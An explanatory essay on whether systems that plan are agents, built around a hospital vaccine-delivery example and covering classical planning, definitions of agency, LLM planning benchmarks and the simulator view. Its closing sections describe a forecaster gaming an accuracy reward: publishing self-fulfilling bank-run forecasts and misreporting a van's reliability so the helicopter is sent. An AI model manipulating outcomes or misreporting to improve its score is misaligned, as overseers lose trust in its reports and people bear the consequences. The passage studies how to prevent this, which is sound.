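# Whether a system that can plan is an agent: describing, simulating, selecting and acting

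## Plans, planning and the four operations

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a course of action by considering what the available actions would lead to. An agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Early robots both planned and acted, since they had to plan to get a box from one room to another. Many programs today plan but don't carry out their plans. A route finder returns a route that a person drives, and a chatbot can write a business plan that nobody carries out. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such a system is already an agent, and about whether it can do as much harm as one.

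Four operations are easy to confuse. Describing is stating what could be done, without predicting results or preferring any option. Simulating is predicting what would happen if someone took an option. Selecting is ranking options by some standard and putting one forward. Acting is carrying out an option by producing an output that brings about a change, and people disagree about what else acting requires. A plan is a specified course of action, possibly with branches, that leads from a situation towards an outcome. For example, "Send the van at noon, and if it has broken down by two o'clock, call the helicopter" is a plan with one branch.

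### One delivery, four systems

A hospital must get vaccines to a town by evening. It has three ways to send them.

| Option | Cost | Probability of arriving on time |
|---|---|---|
| Van | 300 | 0.90 |
| Ferry | 100 | 0.60 |
| Helicopter | 900 | 0.99 |

The hospital's computers might run four programs. The lister only prints the three options. The forecaster prints a probability beside each (0.90, 0.60 and 0.99). The ranker orders the options by a given standard. Sorting by price puts the ferry first, sorting by punctuality puts the helicopter first, and a rule that weighs price against punctuality may put the van first. The dispatcher sends a booking to the transport company, and a vehicle leaves.

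A real product might perform all four operations, but they don't have to occur together. A dispatcher can book whatever a clerk types in, without forecasting or ranking anything. A ranker can take its probabilities from a table that someone compiled years ago.

Which of the four operations, or which combination, makes a system an agent, and what depends on the answer? If the staff book the ranker's top option every time, the vehicle leaves just as surely as when the dispatcher program books it. It is then hard to see why the dispatcher should count as more dangerous, or who should answer for a late delivery. A court or regulator may also have to decide whether a recommendation that nobody ever overrules is still only a recommendation.

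### What a planner computes

Computer scientists distinguished planning from acting early on, for practical reasons. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a problem-solving program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. People called the robot Shakey because its camera shook so badly when it moved (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993, *STRIPS, a retrospective*).

STRIPS described the robot's surroundings with a set of logical statements, such as "box B is at place b". Nilsson and Fikes called each such set a world model. The phrase now usually means a system's whole internal means of predicting how situations change. For each action the robot could take, STRIPS had an operator with a name, preconditions and effects. The effects were a list of statements to delete and a list to add. The program assumed that everything else stayed the same.

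The vaccine delivery can be described in this way. At the start, the vaccines and the van are both at the hospital. The operator *load* requires both facts; it deletes "the vaccines are at the hospital" and adds "the vaccines are in the van". *Drive* moves the van from the hospital to the town. *Unload* requires a loaded van in the town and adds "the vaccines are in the town", which is the goal. A planner that tries every applicable operator in every situation soon has too many situations to search, so STRIPS worked from the difference between the present situation and the goal. Here, the missing fact is "the vaccines are in the town". *Unload* would add it, so the next problem is getting a loaded van to the town. The search ends with the plan *load*, *drive*, *unload*.

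In the lecture slides *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Nau (2025) writes the prediction step as s′ = γ(s, a), where s is the present state, a is an action and s′ is the state that follows. A plan is then a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ for which applying γ with each action in turn, starting from the initial state, produces a state that satisfies the goal. A planner is a program that finds such a sequence.

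Classical planning is neat because it makes strong simplifying assumptions about the world. In the classical planning problem, as Fikes and Nilsson set it out, a single agent makes all the changes, one action at a time, and each action takes effect immediately. The function γ also returns exactly one next state, so the van in a classical plan always arrives. The hospital's problem needs a model that attaches probabilities to outcomes, such as P(on time | van) = 0.90.

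Applying an operator in STRIPS changed only the description of the room and did not move any boxes, so STRIPS would compute the same plan if Shakey had no motors. Each operator had a matching routine, a separate piece of program, and Nilsson and Fikes asked readers to distinguish the two: "Execution of routines actually causes the robot to take actions." Another program, the execution monitor, compared the real room with the plan after each step. It skipped steps that had become unnecessary by chance, retried steps that had failed, and called for a new plan when no part of the old one still fitted.

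For decades the field worked mostly on the planning side of that line. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014), in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, complained that it had produced "numerous planners, but very few actors". They observed that a planner is easy to package because it takes in a problem and outputs a plan. Acting is messier, as in their example of a traveller going from Trento in Italy to Canberra, who books the flights in advance but cannot decide beforehand where to eat in Milan airport, and who must replan when a delay in Hong Kong makes the last connection impossible. Carrying out a plan is sometimes trivial, as in Nau's example of warehouse robots that follow bar-code stickers on a floor that engineers laid out to make every movement predictable. The hospital's dispatcher looks equally simple because it only sends a booking and leaves a driver or pilot to deal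 with the road and the weather.

### The textbook agent

Most students of artificial intelligence meet the word "agent" in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything one can view as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that environment through actuators". A robot perceives through cameras and acts through motors. A program receives keystrokes, files and network packets, and acts by writing files, sending packets or displaying something on a screen.

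Nearly everything qualifies as an agent under that last item. The lister does, because it receives a keystroke and changes what a screen shows, and so do the forecaster, the ranker and the dispatcher. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. Mathematically, an agent is a function f : P* → A, which assigns an action to every possible history of inputs. This definition doesn't require a prediction, a comparison of options or a goal.

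Russell and Norvig acknowledge that their notion of an agent is broad enough to include a pocket calculator, which displays "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", though viewing it as an agent would not help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". A rational agent, in their sense, must also select the action it can expect to score best on a performance measure, given its inputs so far and its built-in knowledge. The measure scores states of the environment, and the designer has to choose it carefully, because a vacuum cleaner that earns points for dirt collected can score very well by dumping the dirt out and collecting it again.

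The choice of measure matters for the hospital too. If the measure is whether the best option is at the top of the screen, the ranker can get full marks while the vaccines are still in the refrigerator. Its score depends on what the staff do next if the measure is whether the vaccines are in the town by evening.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, then "every program is an agent". They defined an autonomous agent more narrowly, as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it senses later through its actions. It does not need anyone else to interpret or use its output. A payroll program fails this test because it runs once and stops, and because what it prints does not normally alter what it reads next. A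 thermostat passes, which they accept in order to have a definition. In the hospital, their test oddly counts the thermostat in the vaccine refrigerator as an agent, but not a ranker that runs once on request or a dispatcher that makes one booking and shuts down.

### Acting for reasons

In everyday speech, an agent is someone who does things for reasons. A nurse who sends a helicopter instead of a ferry can explain the choice, and would have sent the ferry if it had been as reliable. Nobody expects this of a thermostat. Philosophers of action try to explain the difference.

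Some computer scientists use this stronger sense as well as the weak one. In a later textbook, *Automated Planning and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso use "agent" for any entity that can interact with its environment. They then single out agents that act deliberately, meaning that an intended objective motivates them and sound reasoning towards it would justify what they do. They don't count purely internal computation, such as adding 2 and 3, as an action, because it changes nothing in the world. By that rule, the ranker's sorting is not an action either. But they do count communication if its purpose is to change something, and a recommendation on a screen looks very much like communication. They concede in a note that the distinction between computing and acting is less sharp for software than for robots.

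An agent can also be someone who acts for someone else, as an estate agent does. In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) trace the word to the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive, and compare this legal and economic sense, in which an agent serves a principal, with the computer scientist's. In the hospital example, a system can be an agent in one sense but not the other. The ranker works loosely on the hospital's behalf, but it does not book anything in the hospital's name.

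Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities rather than drawing a single line between agents and non-agents. Each capacity comes in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner both rank low on this profile. They note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not usually count as an agent because it takes no actions beyond making predictions. By that reasoning, the forecaster would not count either. The ranker is harder to place because Chai and Railton define decision-making as the capacity to select *and initiate* behaviour, and the ranker only selects.

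### Language models and scaffolds

Language models have made this question pressing. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers developers adjust until it predicts text well. It computes how likely each word or word fragment is to come next in a passage. Ordinary software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model further so that its text answers requests or gets tasks done.

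Such models can now plan about as well as programs built only for planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in the standard formal language for planning and checked every answer with a validation program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them and the best conventional planner solved 234; GPT-3.5, a much older model from OpenAI, solved none. Because a model might recall a plan instead of working one out, they also replaced every meaningful name in the problems with a random string. Gemini still solved 231. Its written reasoning showed that it had recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure, so memory may have helped it with those. On the four types it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had with the original names.

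The model's output is still text. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) describes the bare model as stateless, meaning that it turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards. If it writes "book the helicopter for two o'clock" in a chat window, no helicopter is booked unless somebody reads the line and acts on it.

A scaffold changes that. It is ordinary software around the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the related word "scaffolding" for a model's tools together with the code that connects them to it. In the hospital, the scaffold might give the model the task and a list of commands it may use, one of which books a vehicle. If the model's text contains a booking command in the agreed format, the scaffold passes it to the transport company's system, then gives the company's reply to the model as new input. This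 repeats until the model produces text that marks the task as finished. At the moment of booking, the model may produce exactly the words it would have produced in the chat window.

Foster places agency in this loop. On this account, an agent persists over time, starts actions without waiting for a request, pursues goals and works in surroundings that no designer fully specified. Foster also thinks today's agents differ from older automation because they generate a course of action after they receive the goal, while older systems carried out one that a developer had already written. A planner with no scaffold can already generate a course of action this way, but it lacks persistence and initiative.

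Whether a model behaves the same inside the loop as outside it is a separate, empirical question. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns against inferring what an agent will do from the bare model's answers to questions, because the two differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper concedes that its evidence is preliminary, but the warning is still relevant to any attempt to judge a dispatcher by testing the ranker inside it.

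On 8 and 10 December 2025, one such system was split between Earth and Mars. According to NASA, Anthropic's Claude models studied images and slope data from Mars and generated waypoints for the Perseverance rover, a job that human planners had done for 28 years of rover missions. Engineers ran the drive commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checked more than 500,000 variables and sent the commands to Mars, where the rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* credits Claude with writing the commands as well. Either way, the rover acted on the model's output only after people had approved and transmitted it. The rover also did more than follow commands, since NASA's reconstruction of the second drive shows it evaluating several possible paths over the ground just ahead.

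## Describing: listing what could be done

The lister at the hospital only describes options, printing "van, ferry, helicopter". Endorsing an option means putting it forward as the one to take, and intending it means being committed to carrying it out. People easily read endorsement or intention into a description. "Send the van at noon" could be a bare option, a recommendation or a decision, and a reader can't tell which from the words alone.

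### The shopper and the detective

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe found a way to tell such uses apart. In *Intention* (1957), she imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. If the shopper's list includes butter and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. But if the detective has written "butter" when the basket contains margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. This is true whether the shopper wrote his own list, as an expression of intention, or his wife gave it to him as an order.

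Many philosophers now describe this as a difference in "direction of fit", meaning that beliefs ought to fit the world, while the world ought to fit our desires or intentions. Frost (2012) argues in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises* that this symmetry is false and that Anscombe never proposed it. Unlike a false belief, which is always a mistake, an unfulfilled desire need not be anyone's mistake. On Frost's reading, Anscombe was comparing a judgement with a performance, so someone can make the shopper's kind of mistake only once they have set out to do something.

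The same test applies to a printed plan. Suppose a sheet reads "load the van, drive, unload", but the vaccines went by ferry. If the sheet is a log of the day's deliveries, the log is wrong. If it is the manager's order, the staff made a mistake. If it is one of three options from the lister, nobody made a mistake, because nobody had adopted that option.

A list of options can still be wrong. Anscombe also discussed a man who wants to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it, and she did not count his failure as a mistake in performance. Likewise, if the lister prints "ferry" on a day with no sailings, the list is wrong whatever the hospital then does. A list of options has to match what is possible, much as the detective's list has to match what is in the basket. It is harder to check than the detective's, though, because people never try most of the options.

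Readers may also find an endorsement where there is none. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a study of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, Suchman (1985) recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students took the answers as advice. When two answers conflicted, they supposed that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. A clerk could similarly take the first line of the lister's output as its recommendation.

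### A program or a map

A plan's role also depends on its user. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) contrasted two views. In the first, a plan is a program. A part of the system called the "executive" carries out the steps mechanically and returns control to the planner if it gets into trouble. In the second, a plan is a communication, like directions from a friend. Its user keeps deciding what to do and treats the plan as one resource among others.

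Their example is a set of directions for the three blocks between Agre's flat in Boston and the subway station. The directions were only one sentence long, but three people who didn't know the area followed them without difficulty. The sentence left out a detour round a fence, so a robot that executed it literally would probably have walked into the fence. It also left out crossing one of the avenues, and it named Essex Street, which had no sign near the junction. "Left up the hill" was clear enough because a walker at that corner could see only one hill.

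Agre and Chapman had four objections to treating plans as programs. Working out such a plan can take an impossible amount of computation, and unforeseen events can ruin it. The plan must also spell out every detail that a sensible person would fill in. Finally, something has to match the words in the plan to the objects in front of the executive. Bar codes on every object would make this easy, but it is hard when the plan mentions "the van" and there are six in the yard.

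Suchman reached a similar view from anthropology. A plan, in this account, is like a map, which can leave out a great deal because the traveller can also look at the terrain. Suchman's thesis opens by comparing two kinds of navigator. The European charts a course and tries to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars, and can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe the course. Suchman held that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, and that people state plans beforehand or reconstruct them afterwards, but plans do not determine what they do. Vera and Simon's *Situated Action* replied to this school of thought, which they saw as denying that intelligent systems work by processing symbols.

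Suchman's claim fits Agre's three walkers better than it fits the hospital's dispatcher. The dispatcher is software that sends the booking exactly as it stands, so at that step the plan is a program. The driver who receives the booking uses it as directions and will go round a fallen tree without asking anyone, so at that step the same plan is a communication. A plan that a person has to interpret remains a description until that person acts on it. If software executes the plan line by line, printing it in the right place is enough to send a vehicle.

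### What a list leaves out

All directions leave things out, usually without doing harm. The walker, for example, will see the fence when they reach it. But a clerk who has never heard of the helicopter won't learn about it from the screen.

Suppose the lister prints only "van, ferry", leaving out the helicopter. The best listed chance of arriving on time falls from 0.99 to 0.90. A manager who requires at least 0.95 would have chosen the helicopter but now concludes that the job is impossible. The lister has changed the manager's decision without ranking the options or printing anything false.

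Even the full list of three options is narrow, because whoever compiled the table assumed one vehicle per delivery. This left out two options that many managers would prefer to the helicopter. If the hospital has enough vaccine for two batches, it could send one by van and another by ferry. If the two fail independently, the chance that at least one arrives on time is 1 − (0.10 × 0.40) = 0.96, at a cost of 400. Two vans would give 1 − (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.99, as good as the helicopter, for 600 instead of 900, though a single flooded road could stop both.

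Order and grouping have similar effects. Some option has to come first, and even an impartial-looking alphabetical order puts the ferry, the least reliable option, at the top. Listing the helicopter under the heading "emergencies only" may remove it from consideration almost as effectively as deleting it.

A program that lists options doesn't necessarily select among them, even if its list leaves some out. Whether it selects depends on how the list came about, not on how the list affects the reader. If a programmer has told the program to drop everything that costs more than 500, and the helicopter is missing for that reason, the program does select, because it applies a standard and shows only the options that meet it. If a clerk left the helicopter out of the table years ago, the clerk made the selection and the program only prints the result. If a damaged file lost the entry, nobody selected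 anything. The reader sees the same list in all three cases. This makes a hidden selection harder to challenge than an open ranking, where a reader who disagrees can at least see the lower-ranked options.

### Three ways to produce the same plan

You can't tell from a printed plan how the system arrived at it. For example, Blocksworld is a standard test problem in which a program rearranges towers of blocks one block at a time. Suppose the blocks start in a single tower, with A on B and B on C, and the goal is to have C on A. The shortest plan is to move A to the table, move B to the table and put C on A.

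A system might recall those three steps because it has encountered the puzzle before. It might use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually works but doesn't guarantee the best result, such as "take every tower apart, then build what the goal requires". Or it might search, generating possible moves, scoring where they lead and keeping the better ones. According to *Planning Agents*, almost all planning programs since the first have used some kind of search, going through possible plans until they find one guaranteed to reach the goal.

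If the goal is instead to have A on the table and B on C, search finds that one move is enough. The heuristic takes three moves, because it takes B off C and then puts it back. Recall works only if the system has met this puzzle too. Search counts as planning because it involves considering where actions lead, which recall does not. The heuristic is a borderline case, since whoever invented the rule may have thought about consequences that its user never considers.

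A system can recall stored answers for only a limited number of situations, and every additional yes-or-no fact about a situation doubles the number of possible ones. Twenty such facts give more than a million. Chapman reports that Matthew Ginsberg objected to "universal plans", which prescribe a response for every situation, because they would be exponentially large. A system that solves many large, new problems is therefore probably not looking up whole answers, though it may still be applying a remembered rule.

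Purposeful behaviour is not reliable evidence of a plan either. Agre and Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. Pengi could walk to a cube, kick it into line with a bee, walk round it and kick it again. A planner would have worked out those four steps in advance, but Pengi made no plan. It made the last kick only because the cube was by then in line with the bee.

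### Blocks, branches and shortest plans

In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on a collection of problems called PlanBench and argued that the models retrieved approximate answers and could not track how actions change a situation. Newer models do far better. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while Corrêa and colleagues used problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. On their full set of 360 problems, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 20, and none when random strings replaced the names. Its successor, GPT-5, solved 205 with the original names and 152 with random strings. When Gemini 3.1 Pro solved Blocksworld problems, its written reasoning often followed the heuristic of taking everything apart first. That heuristic also produces valid plans, so a valid plan does not rule out that the model used it.

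Plan length is a more demanding measure, since a crude heuristic usually wastes steps. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan. They built their Blocksworld problems so that a formula gives the answer. Every block on top of a block that the goal mentions costs two actions to clear away, and every goal block after the first costs two more to put in place:

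C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

Here depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and n is the number of goal blocks. The easiest mixed problem has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks are on top of b3 and three are on top of b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

The prompt lists the facts in scrambled order, so the model must first work out which block is in which tower. Bohnet and colleagues compare this to finding a route through a Path-Star graph, a network in which separate paths lead outwards from one central point. The table is the centre and each tower is a path. The hard part is choosing the right path at the start, which requires tracing it back from its far end. The researchers also rewrote the problems as graph puzzles, with nodes and edges instead of blocks and towers, so that the model could not rely on text about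 Blocksworld in its training data.

A validation program checked every plan. In the blocks version, Gemini 3 Pro did as follows:

| What grows from problem to problem | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of towers, their height and the goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Height of the towers, with one goal block | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
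| Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

In the graph version, it solved 14, 14 and 13 problems in the first three sets, so it didn't depend on the familiar wording. LAMA, a conventional planner that accepts any valid plan, solved only seven of the 33 mixed problems. But LAMA had 60 seconds per problem, compared with the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed, so its result is weak evidence of what conventional planners can do.

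Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model simulates the moves step by step in its written reasoning, keeping track of facts such as "block A is clear" as they change. They distinguish this from scripting, which means writing out a fixed routine such as "unstack all". In successful runs, the reasoning grew steadily, by about 47 tokens (words or word fragments) for each step of the shortest plan. However, Bohnet and colleagues cannot rule out that the model is repeating a pattern.

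That concession matters more than the shortest plans do. In the first three sets, the formula is itself a recipe for clearing whatever covers each goal block and then stacking the goal blocks in order. A system that follows the recipe gets the shortest plan without comparing alternatives, and its reasoning would also grow steadily with the length of the plan.

The set with two goal blocks in each tower is more revealing because the recipe wastes moves there. The shortest plan puts the upper goal block straight onto the new tower instead of setting it on the table first. Gemini's valid plans in this set were mostly a quarter to a third longer than necessary. With eight towers, its plan took 110 steps, while LAMA found the shortest plan, which took 84. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that the model fell back on a less efficient heuristic. But Gemini also found the shortest plan for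 72 towers, which took 788 steps, and that is hard to attribute to a wasteful rule.

Gemini probably mixes these methods, and a single valid plan would not show which one produced it. To find out, an investigator can change the problem so that recall, heuristic and search give different answers, or look for signs of look-ahead inside the network. The difference also matters to the hospital. If the bridge to the town closes, a system that recalls last week's plan will print "load, drive, unload" again, while a system that searches will avoid that plan if its world model includes the closure.

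## Simulating: predicting what would happen

The hospital's forecaster simulates by predicting the result of an option that nobody has carried out. It needs a world model to do this, which could be just a table of three probabilities. NASA's virtual copy of the Perseverance rover served the same purpose in far more detail.

A world model that allows for chance gives each possible next state a probability, written P(s′ | s, a), whereas the function γ of classical planning gives a single next state. A program simulates a whole plan by applying the model step after step. For example, one plan sends the van at noon and keeps the helicopter as a backup. The van arrives on time in 90 trips out of 100. Suppose that eight of the ten failures are breakdowns that the hospital hears about by two, and the other two are traffic jams later in the day. Suppose also that a helicopter called at two arrives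 on time with probability 0.99. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98, at an average cost of 300 + 0.08 × 900 = 372. If a plan has too many branches to add up, the program can draw a random outcome at each step, run the plan thousands of times and count the successes.

This plan is nearly as reliable as the helicopter and costs less than half as much, so most managers would choose it. But the forecaster has only simulated the plan, and it would compute the same two numbers for a manager who wanted the vaccines to arrive late.

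### Observed and imposed actions

Records of past deliveries can mislead a forecaster because people had reasons for choosing the vehicle they did. Suppose one day in ten is stormy, and for years the staff have sent the van on calm days and the helicopter on stormy ones.

| | On time in calm weather | On time in a storm | On time in the records | On time if sent every day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
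| Helicopter | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A program that learned only from the records would predict that the van is more punctual, because the helicopter's record comes only from storms. If the hospital sent the helicopter every day, it would be on time with probability 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.99.

Statisticians write the two quantities differently. P(on time | helicopter) = 0.90 is the probability given that someone observes a helicopter leaving. P(on time | do(helicopter)) = 0.99 is the probability if someone imposes that choice whatever the weather. With y for the outcome, a for the action and w for the weather:

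P(y | a) = Σ P(w | a) · P(y | a, w)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(w) · P(y | a, w)

The only change is that P(w) replaces P(w | a). Seeing a helicopter take off is evidence of a storm, but sending one does not cause a storm. Planning requires P(w), and some formal tests for agency rely on the same distinction.

People sometimes treat their own choices as evidence in the first way. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A held one dollar, and box B held either three dollars or nothing. The experimenters told some participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that box B was full only if the AI had predicted they would take only box B. Whatever box B holds, taking both pays a dollar more. Yet in a study of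 601 people, 42 to 45 per cent of those told about the AI took only box B, compared with 15 per cent of those told that a random process had filled it.

Someone who thinks "if I take only box B, it will probably turn out to be full" is treating the choice as a sign of what has already happened, just as an onlooker treats the helicopter as a sign of the weather. Naito and Shirado do not call this irrational, and decision theorists have argued about it for decades, because people who leave box A behind when facing a reliable predictor end up richer. In the experiment, though, the supposed AI made no predictions.

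### Simulating an agent

A good world model for the hospital has to include people. To forecast when the van will arrive, a program may have to predict that the driver will take the coast road to avoid a toll. It can get this right without having any preference about tolls, and it could predict a driver with the opposite habit just as well.

Language models do this on a large scale, since people with goals wrote most of the text that the models learn to predict. By 2022, some writers were describing such a model as a simulator and the characters in its text as things it simulates. They compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern both players in a chess match without favouring either. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied this idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*.

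A developer can turn a model that only predicts the next word into a chatbot by putting a hidden passage before the user's text. The passage describes a helpful assistant and may include a sample conversation. The most likely continuation is what such an assistant would write, so the model produces that. If the passage described a rude assistant, the same model would produce rude replies.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how a chatbot differs from a human actor. The chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers yes or no to each question. At the end, the player asks what the object was, then has the software generate the reply again. The second reply may name a different object that also fits all the answers, because the model only produced answers consistent with the earlier ones and never settled on an object. Shanahan and colleagues think it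 treats characters the same way, keeping many possibilities open and narrowing them down as the conversation continues. They concede that a chatbot could write an object down in hidden notes first. Many current models do write out reasoning before they reply, so the demonstration is weaker evidence about them than about the models of 2023.

On this account, a simulated character can appear to have beliefs and goals, while the simulator "has no agency of its own". One could object that the model is an agent whose only goal is to predict text well. It should then try to make text more predictable whenever it can. Defenders of the simulator view answer that nothing in its basic training would teach it to do this. During that training, the model predicts passages that people have already written, so its outputs cannot make those passages easier to predict.

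A harder objection is that a simulator can do real harm if its output is connected to systems that act on it. Suppose the hidden passage describes a dispatcher who would rather overspend than be late, and a scaffold passes the model's booking commands to the transport company. The model continues the text as that dispatcher would, a helicopter leaves, and the hospital receives a bill for 900. Shanahan and colleagues raise this objection too. Once a chatbot can send email or reach a bank account, they write, a user it has tricked out of real money will find little comfort in knowing that it was playing a role. Calling a model a simulator therefore describes how the network relates to its characters, but is little help in judging how much harm the whole system can do. It does help us predict what would happen if someone changed the hidden passage. A character's goals would go with the character,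 while a goal that training had built into the network would stay.

Training may well produce such goals. Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to base models, which have only learned to predict text, and warned that the distinction between simulator and character may no longer hold after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs. Most models people use today have had such training. If a developer rewards finished tasks across thousands of different prompts, the training favours networks that finish tasks, whichever character the prompt describes.

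### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of a bank run can cause the event it predicts, because customers who read it hurry to withdraw their money. Suppose a program publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run this week. If p is 0.5 or more, customers panic and the run happens with probability 0.95. If p is lower, the run happens with probability 0.10. A forecast of either 0.95 or 0.10 would therefore be accurate, because publishing it would make the run's actual probability match.

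Now suppose the program's developers reward it for accuracy, measured by squared error. The error is (1 − p)² if the run happens and p² if it doesn't. When the true probability is q, the expected error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and it is zero for both accurate forecasts. The second measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster usually can't change that, but here the forecast changes q. Publishing 0.95 gives an expected error of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and publishing 0.10 gives 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. A program that learns to minimise its realised error will therefore publish 0.95, and the bank run will probably happen, even though nobody gave the program a goal concerning banks.

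Statisticians designed scoring rules to reward forecasters in cases where the forecast cannot affect the outcome. A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

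Machine-learning researchers call a forecast that affects the outcome it predicts a performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to "performative utterance", a philosopher's term for words such as "I promise", which perform an action when someone says them. Such a prediction can make itself wrong. If a navigation program predicts that a road will be empty, drivers may fill it. The survey points out that this can happen without anyone deliberately gaming the prediction.

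The problem matters for oracle AI, a long-standing safety proposal for a system that makes predictions but does not pursue goals by itself. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether rewarding an oracle for accuracy would keep it honest. They call a forecast a fixed point if the forecaster still believes it after publishing it. The best-scoring forecast in the bank example is at least a fixed point, but they proved that it is not always one in other cases, even when only one fixed point exists.

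Suppose, for example, that when the program forecasts a run with probability p, the actual probability becomes 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0 leaves it at 0.2, and a forecast of 1 raises it to 0.7. The only accurate forecast is 0.4, which has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A forecast of 0 calms people and makes a run less likely, so its expected squared error is lower, at 0.20. The program therefore gets its best score by forecasting no chance of a run when the real chance is one in five.

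Better scoring rules help only in part. When there are two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues showed how to construct a rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as one likes. Such a rule penalizes errors near some probabilities vastly more than equal errors near others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where the penalties are small. No proper scoring rule can achieve this accuracy with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and it offers a class of rules that avoids the problem in a model where someone can audit the forecaster afterwards.

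The hospital's forecaster would have a similar incentive because its forecasts affect which vehicle the staff send, even though they don't affect traffic or weather. Suppose the staff pick the cheapest option with at least a 0.85 chance of arriving on time, and the developers score the forecaster only on the delivery that takes place. If it reports its true estimate of 0.90 for the van, the van goes and the expected squared error is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. If it reports 0.80 for the van, the helicopter goes and the expected squared error is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The false report improves the score, and nobody finds out because the van is never sent. A forecaster that learned to do this would be choosing the vehicle while appearing only to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues credit the general result to Othman and Sandholm, who studied experts advising a decision maker.

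People's reactions can also make a useless forecast look accurate. In their last study, Naito and Shirado had 201 people play the two-box game five times and learn the result after each round. For half of them the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and for the rest it always predicted that they would take one. Its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent over the five rounds, although it followed a fixed script. The rise came from the group predicted to take both boxes. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Another, more ordinary explanation is that people in that group found box B empty every time, which gave them good reason to start taking the dollar in box A as well.

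### Rewarding accuracy without rewarding influence

In the bank example, the expected error falls from 0.09 to 0.0475 only if training compares the two futures and favours the more predictable one. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that don't make this comparison. These methods hold the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast to match them, then update the probabilities to reflect the new forecast's effect, and repeat. If the program starts with a forecast of 0.3, the run has probability 0.10, so the forecast moves to 0.10 and stays there. If it starts at 0.6, the run has probability 0.95, and the forecast settles at 0.95. These methods remove the incentive to cause a run, but a starting forecast such as 0.6 still makes one likely.

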